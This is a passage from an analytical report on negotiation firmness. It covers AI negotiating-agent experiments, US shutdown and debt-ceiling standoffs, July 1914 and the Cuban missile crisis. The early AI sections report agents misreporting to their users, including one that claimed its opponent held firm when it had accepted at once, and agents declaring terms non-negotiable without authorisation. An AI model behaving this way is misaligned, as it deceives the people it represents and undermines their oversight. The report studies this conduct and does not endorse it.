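Pan and colleagues do not report how often talks failed, but their payout figures include failed talks, so if the firmer agents did lose more deals, better terms in the remaining ones more than made up for it on average. The published transcripts show a limit of 40 turns, shared between the two agents. If this limit applied in every game, each side would have made about 20 offers before a negotiation failed. Agents averaged 5.0 offers with a user and 2.9 without one, so at most about a quarter of the talks with a user and one in seven of those without could have failed. The true rates were probably much lower. The presence of a user may still have increased failures, most likely in the freelance contract, where the engineer won't go below $100 an hour and the manager can't go above $105, which leaves very little room for firmness. In that contract,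 having a user present raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payout by 38% and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 23%. Sonnet may have lost deals or settled for worse ones.

The rules also made firmness low-risk. An agent could propose, accept or consult its user, but it could not walk out, so a refusal never ended the talks before the turns ran out. In one of the $100 games, an agent had an offer of $41 and wanted $43. It would get nothing without a deal, so the critical risk was (43 − 41)/43, or just under 5%. With 21 turns left, one more refusal probably carried less risk than that. The simulated user told the agent to push once more for $43 and, if that failed, to take $41 and "avoid extended brinkmanship". The advice was sensible and shows that a model can take the cost of breakdown into account when the instructions state it.

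Nobody tested whether the models would bargain less firmly if ending without a deal hurt them more. Ending without a deal always earned nothing in six games and 5 points in the camping game, where a good deal earns about 20.

### Setting how dominant an agent is

A designer can also choose an agent's manner directly. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, an apartment lease or a job. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warmer agents reached deals more often but got less from each one. More dominant agents got more from each deal, and dominance had no significant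 effect on how often they reached one.

Dominance seems to help a company buying chairs, with no obvious drawback, but these negotiators were weak, and so many talks failed for other reasons that a small effect of dominance would be hard to see. The agent with the best overall results reached agreement in 81% of its talks, among the highest rates in the competition. GPT-4o-mini also missed nearly half the possible deals in TERMS-Bench.

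Vaccaro and Curhan want to turn this into a method, which they call personality engineering. A researcher uses instructions, examples or further training to give an agent a level of each trait, say 50 out of 100 for warmth and 50 for dominance. The researcher then checks that the agent behaves accordingly, and varies the levels to see which combination does best. Vaccaro and Curhan report no new experiment. They expect the best combination to depend on the situation, and mention the structure of the deal and the balance of power, but they don't mention how much both sides would lose if talks failed. A designer could add that, for instance by lowering dominance when both sides would lose a lot. The control would be crude. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that a step from 60 to 70 may not equal one from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently.

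They also argue that AI agents keep an assigned manner better than people do, staying warm toward a hostile counterpart or dominant in the face of emotional appeals, and starting each negotiation unaffected by the last. The study they cite for this is about AI simulations of people, not bargaining. The models' stable styles in TERMS-Bench give the claim some support, but the other side's tone still mattered in that test. All 13 models kept less of the gain when the opponent's messages revealed its real attitude, although that information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages drew out unnecessary concessions and that pressure made the models' behaviour brittle. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the same model bargained with different firmness in the same game depending on whether a user was present.

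Firmness is mostly useful in a sale. An AI delegate that can't be flattered or worn down protects the company it represents. If the other side's delegate is just as rigid, the two companies lose only one contract.

### If failure cost far more

None of these experiments made failure as damaging as it is in a crisis, so what follows is inference. The next table estimates how four models from TERMS-Bench would have done if each missed deal had also carried a penalty, assuming they bargained exactly as before. A value of 1 equals the whole gain available in a deal.

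| Model | Average result, no extra cost | Each missed deal costs 10 | Each missed deal costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | −6.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0.64 | 0.62 | −1.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.5 |

GLM-5.1 ties for first when failure carries no extra penalty and comes last in the other two columns. Doubao, the softest bargainer of the four, does best in the last column, though it still loses on average. The order of the last two means little, because each missed only one to three of 1,200 possible deals. A 99.9% agreement rate is excellent for buying chairs but far too low when one failure wipes out the gains from a thousand deals. Similarly, if dominance lowered the chance of agreement by one percentage point, few commercial tests would detect the change, but with a failure penalty of 1,000, the average loss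 would be ten times the available gain.

A model might behave quite differently if it knew that failure would be a disaster, and games of Chicken and simulated nuclear crises test this directly. Using spare turns to concede slowly had no penalty here, but in a standoff between armed forces, every extra round is another chance for an accident.

Preference hardening could be worse than plain firmness. A government that hears "non-negotiable" from the other side's delegate may believe it and prepare for war, while that delegate's principal would have accepted less and doesn't know the claim was made. If both delegates do this, each side may conclude that no agreement is possible, like Schelling's buyer and seller whose sworn letters cross in the post.

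False reports to the principal may be the most dangerous habit. They occurred in 13% of the talks with a user, from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and were about as common when the user could read the whole negotiation. In the $100 game described above, the other side's user told its agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if that failed. The agent accepted $43 at once and reported that its opponent had held firm. Its user lost at most a dollar, but a head of government who got such a report in a crisis would believe that the enemy had rejected a compromise that nobody had offered.

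## American budget fights over shutdowns and the debt ceiling

Democrats and Republicans negotiate under two recurring budget deadlines. If they miss the first, federal agencies run out of money and parts of the government close until Congress passes a new law. If they miss the second, the Treasury can no longer borrow to pay the country's bills, and the United States could default on debt that banks, pension funds and foreign governments hold. Mostly the same people negotiate in both disputes, so comparing them is a rough test of whether negotiators become less firm when a breakdown would do more damage.

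### How the two deadlines work

Congress is supposed to pass 12 spending bills before each fiscal year begins on 1 October. It has done so for only four fiscal years since 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). When it is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level until a set date. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so the minority party can usually block them.

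If Congress passes no funding law, the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not approved. Agencies furlough (send home) staff whose work can wait, while people who protect life or property, such as airport screeners, have to work without pay. The shutdown ends when the president signs a new funding law, and the workers then normally get back pay.

The debt ceiling is a legal cap on federal borrowing. Congress sets taxes and spending in other laws, so raising the cap lets the Treasury pay for what Congress has already ordered and doesn't authorise new spending. When the debt reaches the cap, the Treasury uses "extraordinary measures", such as pausing investments in a federal pension fund, which usually let it keep paying its bills for some months. The X-date is the day when these measures and the Treasury's cash run out. After that, the government would have to delay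 some payments, default on its debt, or both (Congressional Budget Office, *Federal Debt and the Statutory Limit, March 2025*, 2025).

The funding deadline is fixed to the minute, but the X-date depends on how much tax comes in and how fast money goes out. In March 2025 the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office expected the X-date in August or September but warned that it could come as early as late May.

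### What shutdowns have cost

Funding has lapsed 23 times since the 1977 fiscal year. Before 1980 agencies mostly kept working through a lapse, and in the following decade most lapses lasted three days or less. There have been six lapses since the start of October 2013, and four of them were far longer than that:

| Shutdown | Full days without funding | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 16 | Republicans: stop funding the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law | The law kept its funding |
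| December 2018 – January 2019 (partial) | 34 | President Trump: $5.7 billion for a border wall | The deal that ended the shutdown had no wall money |
| October – November 2025 | 42 | Democrats: extend health insurance subsidies and reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for the poor | Neither |
| February – April 2026 (Homeland Security only) | 75 | Democrats: restrict the tactics of immigration agents | No restrictions |

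The table leaves out the other two shutdowns, which lasted two days in January 2018 and three days in early 2026. Many accounts also count the day funding resumed, so they put the two longest at 43 and 76 days.

None of the four demands succeeded. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* describes how the Democrats' two attempts failed, and economist Joongsan Hwang's *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (2025) discusses the failure over the wall. The parties still return to the tactic. Agencies' current funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and some Democrats want to withhold their votes unless Congress restricts money for the war in Iran. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* found no widespread support for this.

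One reason for the persistence may be that a shutdown does limited damage to the country. In October 2025, the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) estimated that a six-week shutdown, the length that actually occurred, would delay $54 billion of federal spending and lower output in the last quarter of 2025 by $28 billion. Most of that output would be recovered once agencies caught up on purchases and workers got their pay. The economy would permanently lose $11 billion, less than 0.04% of a year's output, because of the work furloughed employees didn't do. The estimated permanent loss was $7 billion for four weeks and $14 billion for eight, so each extra week cost a little under $2 billion, and there was no particular day when holding out became disastrous.

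The loss falls mostly on people who take no part in the negotiation. About 650,000 federal employees were on furlough in an average week, and another 600,000 worked without timely pay. During the 2026 Homeland Security shutdown, the Coast Guard built up a backlog of 15,000 merchant sailors' credentials, and the agency that protects civilian computer networks furloughed about 60% of its staff. Some contractors get no back pay, and for a family that has already missed a rent payment, back pay comes too late.

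In the 2026 shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, one side could soften the consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), the administration had $10 billion from an earlier law and used it to pay some 70,000 law enforcement staff. Airport screeners went unpaid until 27 March, when Trump ordered the department to pay them too, and a week later he extended the order to everyone else in the department. The shutdown lasted until 30 April. This fits the expectation that negotiators hold firmer when failing to agree does less harm, but the House was also waiting for a separate budget measure to advance, so the money may not have prolonged the dispute.

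### How close the country came to default

*Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) lists debt-ceiling standoffs in 2011, 2013, 2021 and 2023. Each ended without a default. In 2011 House Republicans demanded spending cuts in exchange for a higher ceiling, and Obama signed a deal on 2 August, the day the Treasury had said its borrowing authority would run out. Three days later the rating agency Standard & Poor's removed the country's top credit rating for the first time, citing political brinkmanship among its reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later estimated that the delay had added about $1.3 billion to the Treasury's borrowing costs in fiscal year 2011.

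In 2023 the Treasury first warned that it might run short of money as early as 1 June, then moved the date to 5 June. President Biden signed the debt-ceiling deal on 3 June, two days after the earliest date in the first warning. The rating agency Fitch lowered the US credit rating that August and criticized the repeated last-minute settlements.

The debt ceiling now stands at $41.1 trillion, after Congress raised it by $5 trillion in July 2025. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, expects the debt to reach the ceiling in February or March 2027 and thinks the government might not be able to meet its obligations by August, according to TASS's *US could reach debt limit by February 2027*. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress by then. They might demand that the Medicaid cuts be reversed, as they did without success in the 2025 shutdown, according to Andrew Lautz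 of the Tax Foundation, another research group, in the Hindustan Times's *Tax expert warns US midterms could set up 2027 debt limit standoff*.

### Were the parties less firm when default was possible?

American politicians have repeatedly accepted shutdowns but have never let a debt-ceiling standoff end in default. Yet they were not noticeably more accommodating at the start of debt-ceiling talks than at the start of shutdown talks. They held out for months and conceded in the last days, which suggests that they were about equally firm in both kinds of talks until default was close.

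October 2013 is the best comparison because it combined a shutdown with a debt-ceiling deadline. Republicans let the government stay closed for more than two weeks over the Affordable Care Act. They gave way on the night of 16 October, hours before the date by which the Treasury expected to exhaust its extraordinary measures. A single law reopened the government and suspended the debt ceiling. The timing suggests that fear of default moved Republicans more than the shutdown did, but pressure from the shutdown had also been building, and one episode is not enough to separate the two effects.

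Threatening default also seems to have won more concessions than shutting down the government. Republicans got limits on spending in both 2011 and 2023. Because a default would be so damaging, the side under threat was more willing to concede, which also made the threat more attractive to use. In 2013, when Obama refused to bargain over the debt ceiling at all, Republicans got almost nothing.

Negotiators can reasonably wait until the last days to concede only if everyone knows when those days are. The X-date can move by months, so negotiators who plan to concede just in time may misjudge it. Their success so far is weak evidence that the risk was small. If each of the four standoffs had carried a 10% chance of default, the chance of avoiding default in all four would still have been 66%.

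Investors may deserve some credit for the late concessions. In late May 2023, yields on some Treasury bills due in early June rose to about 7%, a visible warning of a kind that shutdowns don't produce. If politicians respond to such warnings rather than to their own estimates of the danger, they will be cautious only when investors become alarmed in time.

Voting rules also complicate the comparison. In 2025 Republicans raised the debt ceiling through reconciliation, a procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Democrats could not block the increase, so there was no standoff. The funding bill that autumn needed 60 votes, and the government shut down. The different outcomes therefore don't show that the parties feared default more than a shutdown.

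Politicians also care about who gets the blame. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, called the 2025 closure "the Democrat shutdown" in his statement on the Budget Office's findings (2025). In July 2026 the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Democrats would "own the chaos" if another followed, as Free Times reported in *House Passes Short-Term Funding Bill to Keep Federal Government Open* (2026). A party that expects voters to blame its opponent may lose little or even gain from a shutdown that costs the country billions. How firmly it bargains depends on the political harm a breakdown would do to the party itself, and nobody measures that harm as carefully as lost output.

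### Why giving in once can be expensive

During the 2018–19 shutdown Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker, argued that if Trump got his way he would use the same tactic for his next demand. Hwang builds a model around this concern. In each of infinitely many rounds, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. A rejection is a disaster in which both sides get zero for that round. The vetoer privately knows the lowest offer worth accepting, and the proposer privately knows the most he can offer.

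Suppose a weak vetoer needs at least 10 in each round and a strong one needs 20. The proposer would like to offer 10, but he doesn't know which kind he faces. If the vetoer accepts a low first offer, she reveals that she is weak, and he offers 10 in every later round. If she rejects it, he concludes that she is strong and, if he can, offers 20 from then on.

A weak vetoer therefore wants compensation for revealing that she is weak. Say there is a 40% chance that the proposer can offer 20, and she values each round at 60% of the one before. The later rounds are worth 1.5 times the present one in total (0.6/(1 − 0.6)). If she rejects the first offer, she has a 40% chance of getting 10 more than her minimum in each later round, which is worth 0.4 × 1.5 × 10 = 6. She will therefore reject anything below 16 in the first round, although she would accept 10 if there were no later rounds. If she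 values each round at 80% of the one before, the later rounds are worth four times the present one, and the least she will accept in the first round rises to 26. A strong vetoer would accept 20, so no offer can separate the weak from the strong, and this kind of brinkmanship breaks down.

Hwang concludes that brinkmanship rarely succeeds between parties that expect to keep dealing with each other. It works best when the vetoer cares little about the future or believes the proposer can't make a better offer. That belief is hard to sustain in a budget fight, because both sides know the government was running on the old terms the day before.

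Suppose the proposer can afford 25, cares only about average gains, and values later rounds at the same 60%. If he offers 16 and the vetoer is strong, he loses the 5 he would have made by offering 20. If she is weak, he gains an extra 4 now and an extra 10 in every later round, worth 19 in all. He should offer 16 if the chance that she is weak is above 5/24, or about 21%.

Hwang does not examine what happens when the disaster gets worse, but his formulas imply that the proposer becomes more cautious. If each rejection leaves both sides 2 worse off than before, every vetoer will accept 2 less, and the proposer could give up 2 more and still prefer a deal. He now loses 9 if his offer is rejected and still gains 19 if he finds a weak vetoer, so the chance that she is weak has to be above 9/28, or 32%, for the risk to be worth taking.

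In the model, the vetoer can also defend herself by announcing a precondition and refusing even to look at offers that fall short of it, so the proposer can't probe her limits. This resembles Obama's position in 2013. But if the proposer can't meet the precondition, the vetoer still keeps to it, and every round ends in disaster. A government can survive repeated shutdowns, as it did in the 2026 fiscal year, but the damage from a default would outlast the round. Both the warning against giving in and the advice to set preconditions therefore apply better to shutdowns than to the debt ceiling.

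### A threat that hurts both sides together but helps one

Herrera and colleagues study how a small risk of disaster affects a deadlocked negotiation. In each round of their model, two parties consider a randomly chosen deal that falls somewhere between their ideal outcomes. The talks end if both accept it and normally go on to another round if either refuses. Under brinkmanship, each refusal also carries a small chance of a crisis that is worse for both parties than any deal or further delay.

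The table applies their formulas to two patient parties, who value a deal one round later at 99% of the same deal now. An average deal is worth 1 to each party. The threat is a 1% chance of crisis after each refusal.

| | Chance of agreement in each round | Chance that talks end in crisis | Average result for the party hurt less | Average result for the party hurt more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 9.6% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
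| Threat of a crisis that costs them 0.2 and 0.8 | 15.0% | 5.4% | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Threat of a crisis that costs them 4.7 and 5.3 | 25.7% | 2.8% | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Herrera and colleagues prove that when the chance of agreement in each round starts at 50% or less, a small threat of disaster makes agreement more likely but leaves the parties worse off on average. In a severe deadlock, most rounds end in refusal, and each refusal risks disaster. When the parties already agree more often than not, a small threat speeds up agreement at little risk, and their average result improves.

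The party that a crisis would hurt less gains from making the threat, because its opponent accepts worse terms to avoid the danger. In the last row, that party would lose 4.7 in a crisis, nearly five times the value of an average deal, but it still does better than it would with no threat. A party that expects voters to blame the other side for a default could be in this position.

The last two rows show that when the crisis becomes ten times as damaging, both parties become readier to settle and the chance of a crisis falls by about half. Expected damage, which is the chance of a crisis times the combined damage to both parties, still rises from 0.05 to 0.28 because the parties' firmness falls too little to offset the greater harm. In the game of Chicken, equilibrium firmness fell so sharply that a worse crash lowered the expected loss.

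Herrera and colleagues hold the risk constant from round to round, so their model can't show parties holding out until a deadline approaches. They also take the threat as given, without explaining why anyone believes it. Their results count only the effects on the two parties. If the crisis in the last row also caused outsiders a loss of 100, its 2.8% chance would mean they lose 2.8 on average, more than the 2 that the negotiators have to divide. A default would likewise hurt mostly people who had no part in the talks.

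Some members of Congress want to keep shutdown fights from harming outsiders. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, which Senators James Lankford and Maggie Hassan first introduced in 2019, would automatically extend funding for two weeks at a time and keep congressional staff in Washington until the parties agreed. Congress has never permanently enacted such a scheme. Automatic funding would probably make budget disputes last longer, since the model predicts fewer agreements in each round without a threat, but federal workers would get paid during them.

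## July 1914, when governments held firm and war followed

The summer of 1914 can show how firmness leads to disaster, unlike the debt-ceiling standoffs, none of which ended in default. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. By 4 August five of Europe's six great powers were at war, and the fighting eventually killed at least nine million soldiers.

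Austria-Hungary blamed its neighbour Serbia, which hoped to unite with the Serbs living under Austro-Hungarian rule. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary. Russia saw itself as the protector of Slavic peoples such as the Serbs and was allied with France. Britain was on good terms with France and Russia but had not promised to fight for them. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online, 2018) notes that the great powers had settled their previous crises by conference or mediation. As with the debt ceiling, those narrow escapes were weak evidence that the next crisis would end well.

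### From a promise to an ultimatum

Austria-Hungary first asked what Germany would do. On 5 July its ambassador in Berlin, Szögyény-Marich, reported Kaiser Wilhelm II's answer that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support, even in a war with Russia, and should not wait (*The "Blank Check"*, 1914). The Kaiser added that Russia was not at all ready for war. The next day the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, confirmed that Germany would stand by its ally (*Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*, 1914). Nobody had yet demanded anything of Serbia, and Vienna could still have asked for arrests or an international inquiry. Historians call the promise a blank cheque because Germany set no limit on what Vienna could do.

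On 7 July ministers in Vienna decided to make demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. All except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. Then they waited, partly because many soldiers were at home for the harvest and partly because the French president was about to visit Russia. They timed the demands for his departure from Russia, so that French and Russian leaders could not discuss them in person.

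Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours. *Primary Documents* reproduces the ten demands, most of which concerned anti-Austrian newspapers, societies, teaching and officials. The sixth would have let Austro-Hungarian delegates take part in a criminal investigation on Serbian soil. Serbia had reason to fear this because the trail led to the head of its military intelligence.

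Serbia replied 15 minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands on paper, often with conditions, but refused the sixth, which it said would breach its constitution. It also offered to take the dispute to the international tribunal in The Hague or to the great powers. Serbia's prime minister, Pashitch (1914), told his embassies that he had gone as far as he could, and that he received a note rejecting the reply as soon as he got back to his ministry. The Austro-Hungarian envoy could not have accepted the reply because, according to Mombauer, his orders were that "you must break off relations and it must come to war", whatever Serbia said.

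The critical-risk formula assumes that a party can always get A by accepting the other side's terms, but Serbia probably could not. Mombauer doubts that even full acceptance would have saved it, and if she is right, Serbia's firmness made little difference.

### The last eight days

After that the crisis spread from one pair of governments to the next. At each step somebody could still have given way:

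| Date | Step | Concession still open | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia | Austria-Hungary could occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then negotiate, as the Kaiser now suggested | Vienna would not interrupt its war for talks |
| 30 July | Russia ordered general mobilisation | Russia's army could wait behind its border while talks continued | Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready |
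| 31 July | Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising, and France 18 hours to say whether it would stay neutral | Russia could halt, or France could stay out | Russian generals feared that a halt would leave them exposed, and France had promised Russia its support |
| 1 August | Germany declared war on Russia | Germany could fight only in the east | The German army had no current plan for doing so |
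| 2–3 August | Germany demanded passage through Belgium, then declared war on France | Belgium could let the troops through | Belgium refused |
| 4 August | Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain told it to withdraw by that night | Germany could withdraw | The German attack on France depended on the route through Belgium |

Some leaders did try to leave room to back down. France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the border to prevent an accidental clash. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day.

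### Promises that made allies bolder

An ally's promise of help reduces what a country stands to lose if negotiations break down. Suppose Austria-Hungary would gain 10 by getting its way and nothing by backing down, and would lose 90 if it had to fight Russia alone. Its critical risk is 10/100, or 10%. If German help reduces that loss to 10, the critical risk rises to 10/20, or 50%. Austria-Hungary can now reasonably be much firmer, while Germany takes on much of the danger without controlling the negotiation. Austria-Hungary did not declare war on Russia until 6 August, five days after Germany had done so on its behalf.

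German leaders made the promise because they misjudged what it would lead to. According to Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, they assumed that Austria-Hungary would strike at once, that Russia was not ready for a general war, and that the Tsar would not defend a state suspected of sheltering the assassins of a fellow royal. But 23 days passed between the promise and the declaration of war on Serbia. When a European war began to look probable, the Kaiser and the chancellor tried to amend the promise and failed.

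Britain, by contrast, withheld a firm promise of support from France and Russia. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that such a promise would make them readier to risk war, but withholding it allowed Germany to hope that Britain would stay neutral. Any public promise that deters an opponent also encourages the ally. Grey also had little choice, since the cabinet was divided until Germany threatened Belgium.

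### Commitments that nobody else could see

Schelling's tactic works only if the opponent sees the commitment, but Vienna and Berlin hid theirs, sending senior officials on holiday to appear calm. Meanwhile the French and Russian leaders, meeting in St Petersburg, agreed to oppose any Austro-Hungarian measure against Serbia. The historian Christopher Clark notes that they don't seem to have discussed which measures would be legitimate. So by the evening of 23 July, each alliance had taken a position without knowing the other's.

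Military plans also worked as commitments. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its generals planned to beat France quickly, by way of Belgium, while Russia's slower army was still assembling. Every day that Russia mobilised without a German attack made the plan less likely to work. Russian leaders insisted that they could mobilise without going to war. They could, but Germany could not safely wait while they did. Russia's generals had a similar difficulty. Mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would have disrupted a later general mobilisation, so they pressed the Tsar to order the general one.

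On 1 August the Kaiser wrongly believed for a few hours that Britain would stay neutral, and he wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment. The planners had decided years before to attack France first, without knowing what the dispute would be about, as the designer of an automated retaliation system would have to. The plan didn't work as a threat either, because Germany kept the details secret.

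Stephen Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), argues that a widespread belief in the advantage of attacking first helped make the crisis uncontrollable. Others hold the leaders more responsible. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, argues that they understood the hazards, and that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately. The mobilization timetables can explain why there was so little time after 30 July, but not why Vienna wrote an ultimatum that it intended Serbia to refuse.

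### Why the two sides did not settle

War destroys some of what the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should have suited both better. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states that must share $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, and any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 is better for both. If war cost each side $40, it would be worth only $10 to each, and more splits would be better than fighting, so worse wars ought to be easier to avoid.

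One reason wars aren't always avoided is that each side knows things the other does not, such as how much it is willing to suffer, and has an incentive to lie about them. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant its warning, but it would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. Germany also hid its intentions. Its chancellor pretended to support a conference proposed by Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, which may be why Grey gave no strong warning until 29 July.

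Fearon's model shows how a sensible government can end up at war in this way. Take the $100 again, with A's cost of war at 20, but suppose A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. B expects 50 from war minus its own cost, so if A demands 50 + d, B fights whenever its cost is below d, which happens with probability d/40. A's average result is

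(1 − d/40)(50 + d) + (d/40)(50 − 20)

which is highest at d = 10. A therefore demands 60 and accepts a 25% risk of war. This is the car seller's pricing problem with different numbers:

| A's cost of war | Range of B's possible costs | A's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–40 | 70 | 50% |
| 20 | 0–40 | 60 | 25% |
| 40 | 0–40 | 50 | 0% |
| 40 | 0–80 | 70 | 25% |

As in the car sale, A becomes less firm when only its own potential losses rise. In the last row, war would do twice as much damage to each side as in the second. A demands more than in the second row because B has more to fear. The risk of war is still 25%, so the expected damage doubles.

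Letting B announce beforehand how hard it would fight doesn't help. If bluffing carries no penalty, every B would claim to be tough, so A learns nothing and, in Fearon's model, makes the same demand as before. A will believe B only if B does something that a weaker state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and in 1914 mobilisation triggered Germany's timetable for war.

Fearon's other explanation is that no authority can hold states to their promises. Many German leaders believed that Russia's army was growing too strong to beat. Suppose a declining state has a 60% chance of winning a stake of 100 now but only a 30% chance in a few years, and war costs it 20. Fighting is worth 40 to it now but would be worth only 10 later, and its stronger rival would then offer no more than that. The rival might gladly promise it 45 forever to prevent a war, but nothing would make the rival keep the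 promise. Unless the declining state gets large concessions immediately, it does better to fight now. Only a very high cost of war removes this motive. In this example, war would have to cost 60 before fighting now was worth no more than giving up the whole stake.

A big enough advantage to striking first can also leave no deal that both sides would keep. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, war costs each of them $20, and whichever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both that much, so neither can trust the other to keep to a deal. Fearon does not think the advantage was that large in 1914, since the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it left fewer workable deals, and that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to take risks.

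Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Governments also had secrets and could break promises in the earlier crises, which ended peacefully. Fearon accepts that these constant features can't by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't.

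### Was it a game of Chicken?

A side that prefers a fight to a settlement is not playing Chicken, and advice about mutual rigidity doesn't apply to it. It therefore matters whether the leaders of 1914 wanted war, which historians have long disputed. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that his country's leaders had wanted war and planned for it. In Mombauer's related account, most leaders in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one, and Vienna was set on war with Serbia.

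Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across all the governments and puts a smoking gun in the hands of every major character. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) blames the leaders' failings and miscalculations more than the alliance system or a warlike culture. But Otte also writes that Vienna wanted war, so his emphasis on miscalculation doesn't mean he treats every government alike. Readers should be careful about drawing lessons from July 1914, because the evidence is so plentiful that it can support almost any theory. Levy and Vasquez quote a warning about this from the historian Paul Kennedy in *The Outbreak of the First World War*.

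Part of the disagreement disappears when the possible wars are considered separately. The political scientist Jack Levy did this in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990–91), where he asked whether leaders' interests explain the outbreak better than their mismanagement of the crisis. He ranked four outcomes for each government. In his ranking for Germany, the best outcome was a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, followed by a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated settlement, and last a world war against Britain as well.

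On that ranking, Germany was not playing Chicken with Russia, because it preferred even a war with Russia and France to a settlement. Its favourite outcome was for Russia to give way, and it had a reason to concede only if Britain would fight too. The ranking is disputable, particularly in placing a continental war above a settlement, but it fits what the chancellor did. He seriously tried to restrain Vienna only when British involvement looked likely, and by then Austria-Hungary was already at war and Moltke was urging it on.

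So the case that equally stubborn governments blundered into war in 1914 is stronger for Germany and Britain, neither of which wanted to fight the other, than for Austria-Hungary and Serbia, where it is weak. Levy concluded that the alliances and the leaders' interests already made war likely when the Archduke died, and that the leaders' limited room for manoeuvre shrank as the crisis went on.

The chancellor became less firm when he saw that failure would be worse than he had thought, as the critical-risk formula recommends. But he had made his earlier judgment on 5 July, when he thought Russia would probably stay out, and three weeks later he could not withdraw the promise he had made then. A rule that makes a negotiator less firm as the danger grows would have been most useful before Germany gave that promise, when the danger still looked small.

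## The Cuban missile crisis and the deliberate risk of nuclear war

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Neither he nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear war, so the crisis is a clearer example of Chicken than July 1914. It also fits a method of coercion Schelling had described two years earlier, in which a government exploits the danger of a war it would never choose to start.

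### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Few people would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying out the threat would destroy the government too. The government could instead say that it might attack, but Schelling pointed out that it would then be admitting that it might not. The opponent would expect it to prefer not to attack when the time came, and would treat the threat as a bluff. A government could also bind itself so that defiance would certainly lead to war. The threat would then be believable, but there would be no way out if the opponent misunderstood it or could not comply.

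Schelling's alternative is "the threat that leaves something to chance". The government takes a step that raises the risk of war through events it does not fully control, and keeps the risk high until the opponent gives way. In his purest example, a box with a roulette wheel inside has a known chance each day of starting a war, and nobody can switch it off until the opponent meets the demand. Real governments can alert their forces, put troops in the opponent's way or fight a small war that might grow. The opponent only has to believe that false alarms, misread signals or panicking officers could lead to nuclear war, even if nobody would choose it.

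Schelling explained brinkmanship by describing the brink as a curved slope with uncertain footing, where a climber roped to an opponent may slip and drag both down. Standing close to a sharp cliff edge on firm ground would not frighten the opponent, because the climber could choose not to jump.

A government can often deter an opponent from acting by making a threat and waiting, but to make the opponent undo something, it usually has to create a danger and let it continue until the opponent complies. Kennedy had to do the latter because the missiles were already in Cuba.

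### Why the smallest threat that works is best

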